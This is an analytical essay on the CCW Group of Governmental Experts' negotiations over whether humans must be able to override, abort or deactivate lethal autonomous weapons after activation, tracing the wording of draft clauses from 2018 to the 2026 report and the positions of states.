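# Override and deactivation of autonomous weapons in the CCW Group of Governmental Experts

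## The Group, its vocabulary and the 2019 Guiding Principles

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) identify, select and engage targets without a human carrying out those tasks. Suppose a commander sends one to search ten square kilometres for enemy armour over two hours. Forty minutes in, a column of refugees turns onto the road the weapon is monitoring, and the commander wants to stop the weapon. Some designs would let an operator call it off, but with others nobody could stop it before it found a target or ran out of fuel. Since 2017, government experts in Geneva have discussed whether international rules should require that humans be able to stop such a weapon after activating it.

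They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers, through separate protocols. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) lists 128 parties in *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* (2025). Autonomous weapons came onto the agenda in 2013, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and informal expert meetings followed in each of the next three years. The parties set up the Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS (GGE on LAWS, or the Group) in 2016 at their Fifth Review Conference, one of the periodic meetings that can decide on new mandates and protocols. The Group first met in November 2017.

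The Group is open to all CCW parties, to other states as observers, and to international and non-governmental organizations, according to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin's *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*. The GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) lists 73 parties as attending. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and campaigners such as Human Rights Watch also attended.

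Observers can speak and submit papers, but only the parties make decisions. The Group's mandate requires it to work and adopt its report by consensus, so a single objection can block a text. The parties also follow this practice in the wider convention. A statement for the Second Review Conference, held in the United Nations records, affirmed that they had never taken a decision by vote. Critics such as Acheson (2022), in *Procedural tyranny continues at the CCW*, call the consensus rule a veto in practice.

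### Four ways of stopping a weapon

"Stopping" a weapon can mean at least four different acts, which are often treated as one in debate. Delegations described several real systems to the Group in 2018, and the GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) contains examples of most of these acts.

In an *override*, a human changes or countermands what an activated weapon is doing. For example, one delegation presented a defensive system against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds that runs largely by itself because no human could react fast enough. An operator watches it and can intervene, and the system stays switched on after an intervention.

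An *abort* is a human calling off an attack or mission already under way. Another presentation described a naval system in which an unmanned boat releases underwater vehicles to hunt for mines, then sends out devices that make the mines inert. The system does all of this autonomously, but an operator on the mother ship can abort the mission.

*Deactivation by command* goes further by making the weapon inoperable. For example, an operator might send a coded signal that permanently disarms a drone's warhead.

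*Automatic self-destruction or self-deactivation* has the same result without a human command. The example from 2018 is an anti-tank artillery round that releases two munitions over an area the gunner has chosen. Each scans a circle 200 metres across with heat and radar sensors, fires if it detects a target, and otherwise destroys itself. Although the munitions can destroy themselves, nobody can control or abort them after their release.

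Human commands have practical requirements that automatic ones lack. ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a paper for the Group, says that the operator needs to know what is going on, have enough time to intervene, and have a mechanism for doing so, such as a communication link or physical controls. An enemy who jams the radio link can block an override, an abort and a remote deactivation together. A timer inside the weapon would still work, but it cannot respond to circumstances such as refugees on a road.

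The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2022) makes a related distinction between control through the weapon's parameters, the environment of use, and human–machine interaction during use. Override, abort and deactivation by command all belong to the third category. A self-destruct timer is closer to a parameter, because someone sets it beforehand.

### What the CCW already requires of mines

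CCW law has long included provisions on automatic stopping. The United Nations' *Amended Protocol II* (1996), which covers mines and booby-traps on land, defines three automatic mechanisms. Self-destruction destroys the munition, and self-neutralization makes it inoperable. Self-deactivation also makes it inoperable, but by irreversibly exhausting an essential component, such as a battery. The protocol also defines remote control as control by commands from a distance, but uses the term only for setting devices off.

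The strictest numerical limits apply to remotely delivered anti-personnel mines, which artillery, rockets or aircraft scatter over an area. States must design and build them so that no more than 10% of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days of emplacement. Each mine must also have a back-up self-deactivation feature so that, with both mechanisms combined, no more than one activated mine in a thousand may still function as a mine 120 days after emplacement.

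For a field of 10,000 mines, that allows at most 1,000 to survive the first month and at most ten to be live after four months. If the self-destruction mechanism only just meets its limit, the back-up has to disable 99 of every 100 remaining mines.

Hand-laid anti-personnel mines must meet the same standard unless soldiers mark, monitor and fence the minefield to keep civilians out, and clear it before abandoning the area. For mines made before the protocol entered into force, a state could declare a delay of up to nine years. UNODA's *CCW Amended Protocol II* dates entry into force to 3 December 1998, so no delay could run past 2007.

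The rules for anti-vehicle mines are weaker. Remotely delivered ones need a self-destruction or self-neutralization mechanism and a back-up only "to the extent feasible". Governments later tried to tighten this by limiting the "active life" of such mines, or how long they stay dangerous. A 2006 coordinator's report in the United Nations archive describes active life as one of the two most contentious issues in those talks, with no consensus solution in sight. The options were a binding rule, a rule that each state could accept or reject, and a non-binding best practice in an annex.

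The protocol is only a partial precedent for autonomous weapons. In it, CCW parties agreed to numerical standards requiring some weapons to stop working automatically, but their concern was mines that remain active after they no longer serve a military purpose. A compliant mine may be as lethal to a civilian on day 29 as on day one, and the protocol does not require anyone to be able to switch it off.

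### The 2018 discussions: "use and abort"

The Group discussed human commands in April 2018, when it was chaired by Amandeep Singh Gill of India. Delegations considered whether the possibility of interrupting or aborting a system should be a defining characteristic of LAWS. The GGE on LAWS's *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018) calls this a "stop button". Delegations also asked whether a system with a manual override, a self-destruct function or a self-deactivate function fell under the Group's mandate.

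If the definition of an autonomous weapon excludes any weapon with an override, a rule requiring an override would have nothing to regulate, because every weapon left in the category would lack one by definition. The April summary left the override for later discussion, along with other disputed characteristics such as lethality. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) contains a later working characterization, based on whether a system *can* identify, select and engage a target without intervention. On a natural reading, a weapon with an override still qualifies, since the operator's ability to intervene does not remove the weapon's ability to act without intervention.

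Gill also gave delegates a diagram, later known as the "sunrise slide", of the points at which humans deal with a weapon. In April it had four stages: research and development; testing and evaluation; deployment, command and control; and "use and abort". The August version, in the GGE on LAWS report of 2018, adds political direction before development and an assessment after use.

The "use and abort" stage included calling off an attack in the Group's official scheme, but only as a point where human involvement might occur. The scheme does not require states to be active at every stage. Some delegations argued that no single touch point could describe the human role, and that spreading control across several stages did not dilute responsibility. On that view, a state that tests a weapon thoroughly and deploys it carefully might reasonably do little once it is in flight.

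Other delegations went further, according to the Chair's summary annexed to the same GGE on LAWS report. Some said that the operator must keep the capacity to intervene, as in current civilian applications, and that humans should be able to disengage a system if required. There was also a call to maintain communication links between the weapon and the chain of command, even if only intermittent. Gill summarized these views on his own responsibility, and they did not bind anyone.

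The agreed conclusions were much more cautious. They state that humans must keep responsibility for the use of force, but they say only that this "could extend to intervention in the operation of a weapon" where intervention is feasible and necessary to comply with international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict.

The anti-tank round helps to explain the caution. By 2018 it had been in service for fifteen years and had passed legal weapons reviews in two states, although nobody can abort it after release. The reviewers evidently did not think that existing law requires an abort function in every weapon. A flat requirement would have made a munition already in service non-compliant or forced the Group to write an exception for it. The presenter argued that the munition's precision allows a smaller footprint than a traditional explosive warhead. That argument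 concerns harm to the surroundings and does not address what happens when the gunner learns something new a moment after firing.

### The eleven Guiding Principles

The 2018 report also contained ten "possible guiding principles". In 2019, when Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia chaired the Group, it dropped the word "possible" and added an eleventh principle, on human–machine interaction. The CCW parties adopted the principles that November, and the United Nations' *Final report* (2019) of their meeting includes them as an annex.

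None of the eleven Guiding Principles requires that a human be able to stop a weapon after activation. The words override, abort, deactivate, intervene and self-destruct do not appear in them. Several principles address related matters, however, and delegations could later interpret them broadly.

Under principle (b), humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and this should be considered across the weapon's entire life cycle. That decision may be the decision to launch, and a commander who fires a weapon that nobody can recall remains answerable for firing it. The principle is therefore compatible with a weapon that has no abort function. Principle (d) requires weapons to operate within "a responsible chain of human command and control". Here "control" refers to a military hierarchy, and an unguided artillery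 shell can meet this requirement.

Richard Moyes identified a gap here in *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019), which he wrote for Article 36, a UK non-profit that shares its name with the treaty provision on legal reviews of new weapons. He argued that a commander could be formally accountable without being reasonably responsible for the outcome, if the institution had authorized a system with too much scope for action. In the case of the refugee column, for example, the commander answers for the launch but had no means of acting on what came afterwards.

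Principle (c), added in 2019, is the closest of the eleven to a rule on stopping a weapon. It provides that human–machine interaction, which "may take various forms and be implemented at various stages ...", should ensure that the potential use of these weapons complies with international law. The quality and extent of the interaction depend on factors including the operational context and the weapon's characteristics.

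States that want a duty to keep weapons stoppable can argue from this text that in a crowded town, where circumstances change quickly, only a live link to the operator will ensure compliance. Opponents of such a duty can answer that testing, legal review and tight limits on area and duration are also forms of interaction, and that they are enough on the open sea. Both readings are reasonable. Moyes thought the text useful only "as a placeholder for more substantial work elsewhere", which seems right on the question of stopping weapons.

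Most delegations in 2019 spoke of "human control", which suggests more plainly than "human–machine interaction" that someone can still act on the weapon. Australia and the United States disliked the term, and the United States preferred "human judgement". Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report that the Group removed "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from its 2019 report at US insistence, despite criticism from Brazil and Costa Rica, among others. "Human–machine interaction", already familiar from the 2018 stages, became the overarching term. It is easier to agree on because it commits a state to less, covering both setting a target type before launch and pressing an abort button.

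Under principle (g), states should assess and reduce risks as they design, develop, test and deploy emerging technologies in any weapons system. An abort link or a self-destruct timer would be an obvious way to reduce risk, but the principle mentions neither and sets no threshold of risk above which a state would need one. Its list of phases also ends at deployment, whereas the 2018 scheme had treated "use and abort" as a separate stage. Article 36 objected that a sentence about any weapons system hardly addresses autonomy, though Moyes also thought its loose wording might allow wider assessments, including of unpredictability within a system.

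The opening paragraph of the principles affirms them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and UNODA's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* describes them as a guide for the Group's future work. They are not a treaty, and a state does not breach any of them merely by fielding a weapon that cannot be stopped once activated.

Delegations knew they had not settled whether humans must be able to intervene after a weapon is activated. The *Chair’s summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (GGE on LAWS, 2019) records several delegations' view that human control depends on this ability. Others reply that every weapon has a point after which intervention is impossible, and some add that many existing weapons allow no real-time supervision. Principle (c) could satisfy both camps because it does not specify when human-machine interaction must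 take place. The question of timing became harder to avoid once the Group turned to drafting, first with proposals to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest (the "two-tier approach"), and from 2024 with the Chair's successive drafts (the "rolling text").

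## How the wording on deactivation changed from 2022 to 2026

A two-tier instrument could require the ability to stop a weapon in either tier. In the first tier, this requirement would ban every autonomous weapon that nobody can stop after launch, including the anti-tank round already in service. In the second tier, it would be one of several conditions on the use of lawful weapons, and drafters could soften it or offer an alternative. The ICRC chose the second tier in its 2021 recommendations to states. It proposed banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and regulating the others through limits on their use and a requirement for human supervision that allows timely intervention and deactivation.

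The United States and its partners, who first tabled draft articles in 2023, also worked with two tiers. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists a later version with eleven sponsors, among them Australia, Japan, Poland, the Republic of Korea and the United Kingdom. That version's title includes the phrase "prohibitions and other regulatory measures on the basis of international humanitarian law". Articles written on that basis can call for a stopping mechanism where existing law already makes one necessary, but they are unlikely to create a new duty covering every autonomous weapon.

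The Group's 2023 report did not list deactivation among its measures. States were to limit, when necessary, the types of targets a system can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. Digital Watch also highlights these limits in its summary. Operators were to receive training and instructions. A state could follow all of these measures with a weapon that nobody can recall, provided that the weapon searched a small area for a short time. People set the limits on targets and operation before launch. The later drafts keep those limits almost unchanged and add deactivation as a separate item.

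### The rolling text, November 2024 to December 2025

Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, who chaired the Group from 2024 to 2026, introduced the rolling text in the second session of 2024. It had five numbered parts, which delegates call boxes. Box I characterizes LAWS, Box II restates existing law and Box III contains the prohibitions and restrictions specific to LAWS. Digital Watch describes a version of 8 November 2024, and Reaching Critical Will dates the next one 26 November. In den Bosch revised the first three boxes on 5 and 6 March 2025 and issued a consolidated text on 12 May. The revisions he circulated that September dealt only with Box I.

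Box III changed again in the version of 18 December 2025. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports the Chair's explanation of the changes. The Chair moved "context-appropriate human judgement and control", the text's phrase for the human role, from the restatements of existing law in Box II to Box III, and cut duplicated paragraphs there.

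The move affects how one reads the deactivation clause, which is paragraph 7D of Box III in the GGE on LAWS text of December 2025. Paragraph 6 states that human judgement and control are needed for compliance with international law, and paragraph 7 lists five measures for achieving them. The drafters therefore treated deactivation as a means of exercising human judgement and control, and they put it in the second tier, separate from the prohibitions in paragraphs 1 to 3. None of those prohibitions covers a weapon merely because nobody can stop it. Paragraph 2 comes closest, since it bans the use of LAWS whose effects in attack cannot be "anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances, but a commander can limit effects before launch as well as after it.

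### Paragraph 7D, word by word

Under 7D, states should ensure that LAWS "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" a self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralization mechanism.

The verb *should* in the opening line of paragraph 7 governs all five measures. It is weaker than the wording of paragraph 4, which uses "shall" for refraining from making or transferring LAWS that cannot comply with IHL, and of paragraph 8, which provides that the listed measures "must be taken into account" in design, development and use. Together, paragraphs 7 and 8 would oblige a state to consider deactivation when it designs a weapon, but not to build deactivation in. The opening line also introduces the measures with "inter alia", so a state may rely on unlisted measures as well.

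*Can be deactivated* describes a capability that nobody has to use on a given occasion. The phrase also does not specify who does the deactivating, such as "by a human operator". The natural reading is that someone outside the weapon sends a command, because the second half of the clause deals separately with mechanisms that work by themselves.

7D sets no time limit for *in a timely manner*, unlike the 30-day and 120-day limits for scattered mines, and it sets no acceptable failure rate either. The phrase could mean soon enough to prevent a particular unlawful strike, which would be seconds for a munition already diving at a vehicle, or soon after the weapon has served its purpose, which might be hours. Grammatically, the phrase applies only to the first half of the clause. A self-destruct mechanism would satisfy the second half whether it operated after half an hour or after a week, although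 7B separately calls on states to limit the duration of an operation.

Under the wording *and/or*, a state can comply with a deactivation capability, an automatic mechanism, or both. For example, two munitions could take off at noon to search the same ten square kilometres for armoured vehicles. Munition A has no timer, but its operator can send an abort command over a data link that calls off the attack and disarms the warhead. Munition B has no data link, but destroys itself after 30 minutes. If a column of refugees turned onto a road in the search area at 12:10, the operator could call off Munition A, but no one could call off Munition B in the 20 minutes before it destroyed itself.

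The operator of munition A sends the command, and the weapon is harmless a minute later. Munition B keeps searching for 20 minutes, until 12:30, and its users cannot stop it if its sensors mistake a tractor for a tank. Both comply with 7D, because munition A satisfies the first half of the clause and munition B satisfies the second. The clause therefore does not require a human override, or any human command after launch.

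Munition A is not safer in every case either. If the enemy jams its link at five past twelve, the operator can no longer reach it, and it may keep flying until its fuel runs out, well after munition B has destroyed itself. A plain "and" in 7D would have excluded both designs by requiring both a link and a timer. Deleting the automatic alternative would have excluded munition B, at least if "deactivated" means deactivated by command.

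Munition B can comply with 7D and still be unlawful to use. Under 7B, its users should be able to anticipate and control its effects adequately, and paragraph 5 repeats the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions. Thirty minutes without recall may be acceptable over open desert but unlawful over a road that civilians are using to flee. The objection in the second case is to the munition's likely effects there, so a shorter timer or a smaller search area might meet it without adding a way to recall the weapon.

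### Mission parameters in 7C

Human intervention does appear in the neighbouring paragraph, 7C. Under that paragraph, states should ensure that a system cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters "without human intervention", including through machine learning while it operates. Mission parameters are the limits someone sets beforehand, such as the search area and target types.

7C restricts the machine. If munition A's software finds no armour in its ten square kilometres, it may not extend the search to the next valley unless a human approves. But 7C gives no human the power to narrow the search once the munition is flying. Munition B satisfies 7C because neither its software nor its users can alter anything after noon. Together, 7C and 7D permit a weapon that stays within its original instructions and then destroys itself, with no human contact between launch and detonation.

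The word "significantly" also left room for small changes without approval. Acheson reports that some observers raised concerns about it at an online consultation in January 2026. The September 2026 drafts show that the Chair later changed the adverb twice.

### The drafts of June to September 2026

UNODA (2026) lists another rolling text, dated 5 June 2026, and a draft final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/CRP.1, which the Chair circulated on 7 July. From then on, the elements had paragraph numbers instead of box numbers. The paragraph numbers of the same measures changed several times during the September session, so a reference to "paragraph 36" is ambiguous without a date.

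| Text | Date | List of measures | Mission parameters | Deactivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling text | 18 December 2025 | Box III, para. 7 | 7C | 7D |
| Draft final report (CRP.1) | 7 July 2026 | para. 36, as Human Rights Watch cites it | on the list | on the list |
| Chair's additional suggestions | start of the September session | para. 38 | 38C | 38D |
| Revised draft (CRP.1/Rev.1) | 3 September 2026 | para. 37 | 37D | 37E, if kept in the same order |
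| Text shortly before adoption | 4 September 2026 | para. 36 | 36D | 36E, if kept in the same order |

The draft still included deactivation among its measures when the session opened. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, urged states to retain several measures, including the ability to "deactivate or neutralize" the weapon. By then, the Chair had offered additional suggestions that reworked this part of the text. A machine-made transcript of the debate on those suggestions, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records the United Arab Emirates approving 38D, under which LAWS can be "deactivated or neutralized in a timely manner". Sri Lanka described 38D in nearly the same words.

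If the two delegations described this version exactly, it differed from 7D in two respects. "In a timely manner" now covered neutralization too, so the length of munition B's timer would have mattered under this clause. The text also distinguished less clearly between outside deactivation and built-in mechanisms. In Amended Protocol II, neutralization is something a device does to itself, and a timer that disables a munition after 30 minutes could count as neutralizing it. Munition B would probably still have complied, as long as 30 minutes was timely. The US delegate referred to "the neutralization and destruction paragraph", which suggests that self-destruction may also have remained in the text.

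China and the United States each proposed a replacement for 38D that would have loosened it. China proposed that, when states develop LAWS, "appropriate deactivation and self-destruction capabilities should be incorporated as needed", which would let the developing state decide whether a weapon needs either capability. The United States proposed measures, "to the extent feasible", to neutralize or deactivate a weapon "when it no longer serves the military purpose for which it was activated". That wording resolves the ambiguity in "timely" in favour of the second meaning. It would not help the refugees at ten past twelve, because the weapon would still be serving its purpose of destroying armour.

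The United States covered that situation in a separate measure to "redirect, suspend, or cancel an engagement" or otherwise monitor the weapon and intervene, also "to the extent feasible". Of the wordings proposed for the list of measures, this one described human intervention during an attack most directly. But the qualifier still allowed a state to field munition B wherever it judged a data link infeasible.

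The text also changed how strongly it called for the listed measures. The December 2025 version used "should", while the later version opened by stating only what the measures include. Norway's delegate called the new line "quite clever" because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. The ICRC argued that the measures were already a minimum, because 38D only required that a user be *able* to deactivate the weapon.

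In 38C, the Chair replaced "significantly" with "substantially", and the text now required a human to execute or authorize the change. It did not specify which human. Belgium worried that an employee of the manufacturer might qualify and asked for "a human operating the system".

### "Control and human judgment"

The additional suggestions also changed the Group's main phrase from "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment", although a separate paragraph still made the human role depend on context. "Human" had applied to both nouns, but in the new order it applies only to "judgment". Pakistan objected that a reader could take "control" to mean a machine's control of itself.

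The Chair partly answered this in the next sentence, which had human beings exercising control "directly or indirectly". For deactivation, "indirectly" probably matters more than the word order. An operator who sends munition A an abort command controls it directly. An officer who sets munition B's timer before launch can claim to control it indirectly, and so to satisfy the paragraph, even with no means of reaching the weapon. The sentence also required humans to determine from the anticipated effects that the use will comply with IHL, but Norway read this as suggesting that a determination before activation would be enough. Ireland proposed instead that humans retain the capacity to give effect to their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". Finland thought this could require operators to be able to intervene at any point, which munition B would not allow.

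The Chair kept his own word order in the revised draft of 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript, he said when presenting it that morning that he had split one of the measures in two, which moved mission parameters from C to D, and that "material" would replace "substantially" throughout. He did not mention deactivation. In the same draft, he deleted the old paragraph 34, which contained the rule against manufacturing or transferring LAWS that cannot comply with IHL.

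That afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots warned that the measures could now be read as an "optional menu". It also objected to the phrase "as feasible" in the new paragraph 36. The phrase applied to the factors that humans should consider when exercising judgment, not directly to the ability to deactivate a weapon. Still, Sri Lanka feared that it would turn a legal duty into an operational preference.

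### The adopted report

The Group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, officially on Friday 4 September, though delegates "stopped the clock" and finished early on Saturday. Statements made around the adoption show that the report still contained a list of measures, but they don't establish that deactivation was still on it.

The strongest evidence for the list comes from Türkiye, which put its understanding of the text on record on 4 September, before the evening meeting that adopted it. Its delegate refers to mission parameters as paragraph 36D in the United Nations transcript. The paragraph number had dropped by one since the day before, but the letter was the same, so the measures listed before mission parameters were probably still there. Deactivation had followed mission parameters in every earlier version with known lettering and may have done so again, but the delegate did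 not mention deactivation and the text was not yet final.

The following week, in den Bosch presented the report to the committee preparing the Review Conference. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, he described a requirement for control and human judgment, a specification of how humans exercise them, and "relevant measures in this regard", which he did not list. At the same meeting, Austria complained that paragraphs had been deleted and that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, so any item may have been altered.

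Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text dropped references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It does not list deactivation among the removals. Human Rights Watch had asked states a week earlier to keep the deactivation measure, so it would probably have reported an outright deletion. The omission is weaker evidence that the wording stayed the same, because a short summary could leave out an added qualifier such as "to the extent feasible".

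Removing the references to design may matter for deactivation even if the clause itself did not change. Engineers have to build a data link or a self-destruct timer into a munition before it is fielded, and under the December 2025 text states were to take the measures into account at that stage.

Türkiye listed six paragraphs in which the text used "must", and the paragraph containing the measures was not among them. Türkiye said the list was not exhaustive, so the omission only suggests that this paragraph did not use "must". The Chair described the outcome as a set of elements "without prejudging its nature", and the Group recommended that the Review Conference endorse these elements. Even if worded as a firm requirement, a deactivation clause in such a document would not by itself oblige any state to make its weapons stoppable.

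## Should humans have to be able to stop a weapon after activation?

Few delegations in 2026 wanted an operator to supervise an autonomous weapon from launch to impact. Ireland, Norway and Pakistan wanted firm wording on human control but accepted text under which control need not be constant or direct. They disagreed with Israel, Singapore and the United States on the narrower question of whether people must keep some means of acting on a weapon after activating it or may make all their decisions beforehand.

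### The case for a duty

Ireland made the fullest case for human control after activation on the morning of 1 September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript. It proposed that humans keep the judgment needed to determine that a weapon's effects will comply with international humanitarian law (IHL) in the circumstances of its use, and the ability to act on that judgment throughout the operation.

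The argument is that the longer a weapon runs after a commander approves a search, the further the facts may drift from what the commander knew. An empty road at noon is much better evidence about the road at 12:05 than at 1:45. Ireland did not want one decision before activation to stand in for human judgment indefinitely, so it wanted to keep a limit on how many engagements a weapon may carry out by itself, which the Chair had suggested deleting. Norway explained that once a weapon reaches such a limit, a human has to authorize any further attacks.

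Ireland also maintained that states already meet its standard in practice. The anti-tank round is hard to reconcile with that claim, since nobody can intervene after its release. Ireland could answer that the round operates too briefly for the gunner's judgment to become outdated, but its proposed sentence contained no exception for brief operations.

Pakistan defended the word "capacity". Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that in March 2026 the United States suggested replacing "human control" with "good faith human judgement and care". Many delegations thought this too weak. According to the United Nations transcript of an afternoon meeting in September, Pakistan's delegate returned to the difference between care, which is a standard of conduct, and capacity, which is an ability to act. A commander who studies the map, checks the road and launches in good faith has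 taken care. But if refugees then appear and the commander cannot stop the weapon, having taken care does not protect them.

Panama considered human control necessary for establishing who is responsible for a war crime. Sri Lanka pointed out that criminal liability depends on intent and knowledge, and it saw timely deactivation as a way to prevent gaps in responsibility. A commander is already responsible for the launch, so the gap is smaller than this argument implies. But a working abort command creates a second decision that a court can examine, such as an officer's choice to leave the weapon running after seeing the refugees.

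Cuba wanted the text to mention an effective capacity for human intervention, correction or deactivation. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep all the listed measures at their existing level of detail, because they show militaries how to put judgment and control into practice. Human Rights Watch treated the ability to deactivate a weapon as part of human control, and was willing to leave other improvements to later negotiations if states kept deactivation in the text.

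Some states that were flexible about how firmly to word the measure also supported it. The United Arab Emirates called deactivation an important operational guarantee if a system departs from its task or legal requirements. Italy wanted to keep automatic and manual deactivation as additional protection.

### The case against a fixed duty

Israel objected that presenting "human judgment and control" as a single concept strongly suggests that humans supervise the weapon continuously. In its view, people can exercise judgment when they design a system, set its operating limits, plan the mission and decide to activate it. Israel wanted the text to focus on the legal outcome and leave the decision-making process to states. If one army complies with IHL by confining a weapon to a small patch of desert and another does so by keeping a live link to the weapon, there is no legal reason to prefer the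 second method.

Belgium and Ireland thought that under this approach the Group would merely restate IHL. Telling engineers that the finished weapon must be used lawfully does little to help them decide whether to fit a data link.

Russia accepts that human control is important for ensuring compliance, but would let each state decide on its forms and methods. Its delegate took this position at the preparatory meeting a week after the Group finished, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and thought that LAWS could reduce the harm done in war. Austria warned at the same meeting that many different national approaches could undermine the law. Under the Russian approach, two states could field the same munition and disagree about whether it needs an abort function, with no common standard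 to settle the question.

The United States held that "control" and "human judgment" are not legal standards. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that militaries have built automated controls into weapons for decades, and that these controls carry out human judgments about the law. Because states have different treaty obligations and implement them differently, the United States preferred a longer list of measures that each state could draw from.

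The United States objected to "in a timely manner" because IHL sets no abstract time limit on how long a weapon may operate. But it acknowledged Ireland's worry about the time between judgment and effect, and offered its measure on cancelling an engagement in response. It credited India with observing that a weapon's mission can be aborted in various ways. By September, then, the United States agreed that calling off an attack can be a useful safeguard. Its disagreement with Ireland was about whether a state must provide for this safeguard where the state considers it infeasible.

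The United Kingdom and Canada took a position between these camps. On 31 August the United Kingdom stressed that the human is the legal agent and that a weapon exercises no judgment, according to the United Nations transcript. States respect the law through "measures of control", which may govern the people using a weapon, the weapon itself or its surroundings. A live abort link would be one such measure. The British delegate argued the next day that focusing on a single point in a weapon's life cycle would neglect other governance that also supports lawful conduct.

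Canada said that people use judgment to decide how much control an attack needs, and that they can exercise this control directly or indirectly, before or during the attack. By this reasoning, a commander might accept munition B's timer over empty desert but insist on munition A's data link near a town. Canada would not make this a general rule, because it did not regard the listed measures as existing or cumulative obligations. According to the United Nations transcript, it told the Group on 3 September that it could accept the Chair's revised draft as presented.

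### China's termination criterion

China's definition of the autonomous weapons that states should ban includes being impossible to stop. Its 2018 position paper to the Group listed five basic characteristics of LAWS: lethality, autonomy throughout the task, the impossibility of termination once started, indiscriminate effects, and the ability to evolve through learning beyond human expectations. Its 2022 paper applied the same characteristics to "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which China would prohibit. "Acceptable" weapons could be highly autonomous, provided humans could suspend them at any time.

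If a weapon must have all five characteristics to fall under the ban, the ban covers very little, although it appears to give great importance to whether a weapon can be stopped. A state could exempt a weapon by adding an off switch, and few armed forces would want a weapon that kills indiscriminately and that nobody can stop. Users cannot call back the anti-tank round, but the ban would not cover it because it searches for particular targets and does not evolve.

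Munition B fits neither of China's categories. Nobody can suspend it during its 30 minutes, so it does not meet the description of an acceptable weapon. But it also lacks several characteristics of an unacceptable one.

In September 2026, China's delegate called human control a core element but defended the "as needed" wording, according to the United Nations transcript. The delegate argued that capabilities and circumstances vary, and that some small systems deactivate automatically after losing their connection. China would thus use the impossibility of termination as a criterion for banning weapons, but would let states decide when other weapons need a means of termination.

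### Is there time to intervene?

Singapore objected to the Irish proposal. Its delegate said that threats in air defence arrive within seconds, and that a human is unlikely to have the cognitive ability or capacity to intervene meaningfully. He also thought that requiring a capacity to act throughout the operation implied constant human control, which contradicts the notion of autonomy.

Defenders may have only seconds to act against an incoming missile. Suppose a radar detects a missile 15 kilometres away, approaching at 900 metres per second. It will arrive in about 17 seconds. The defenders want to destroy it at least 3 kilometres out, and their interceptor flies at the same speed. The missile reaches that distance after 13.3 seconds, and the interceptor takes 3.3 seconds to get there, so they must launch it within ten seconds of detection. If five missiles arrive together, a person who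 has to consider each one has two seconds per missile.

An operator can supervise a fast system without approving each shot, as with the rocket-defence system presented to the Group in 2018. If the crew learns that a civilian helicopter is about to cross the area, it can switch the system to hold fire before any missile appears. Ireland did not propose requiring human approval for every interception, which would defeat the purpose of such a system.

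Norway gave Singapore a similar answer. It read the Irish wording to mean that, when the law requires a judgment, people must be able to apply the result to the system at that time. That reading is sensible, but the phrase "throughout the operation of the system" could also cover the interceptor's last three seconds of flight. Finland objected that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can abort the attack. Germany thought the phrase might imply constant oversight, which IHL does not require. Finland and Germany both wanted to delete the phrase and keep the rest of the sentence.

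Their shorter version would have solved the air-defence problem, but it didn't mention time. A state could therefore claim it was enough that its commanders had the capacity to give effect to their judgment until launch. Norway's amendment dealt with the difficulty better. It specified that humans must be able to act "where reassessment is required by changing circumstances", a requirement that would matter a great deal during a two-hour search but hardly at all during a three-second interception.

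Finland also suggested that a weapon's own software could abort an attack at any point in an authorized operation, including when a human no longer could. Such software might stop munition B from diving at a vehicle that turned out to be a bus. But it would work only in situations its designers had anticipated, and some decisions to stop involve legal judgment, such as whether the expected harm to refugees outweighs the value of destroying a tank. Czechia opposed treating the measures as a mandatory checklist but insisted that humans must not transfer legal assessments to another autonomous system.

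### When the enemy jams the link

In a debate about mission parameters, Türkiye wanted systems to keep enough autonomy to defend themselves, navigate safely and complete their missions under electronic warfare, cyberattack or degraded communications, according to the United Nations transcript. The same conditions can prevent an abort command from reaching the system.

Designers therefore have to decide beforehand what a weapon will do when it loses contact. If it carries on, it may complete its mission, but nobody can stop it. If it disarms itself, as China said some small systems do, it becomes safe for the refugees, but the enemy can protect its tanks with a jammer. As a compromise, the weapon could search for another five minutes and then disarm. That would limit how long it could operate without anyone being able to stop it, but it would give the enemy a reason to keep jamming for five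 minutes.

The military objection to automatic disarming is serious. Weapons are given autonomy partly so that they can keep working without a communications link, and a rule that disables them whenever the link fails would remove this advantage where the fighting is heaviest. Jamming is a weaker argument against requiring some way to stop a weapon, because jamming doesn't affect a timer and a link can still be useful when it works.

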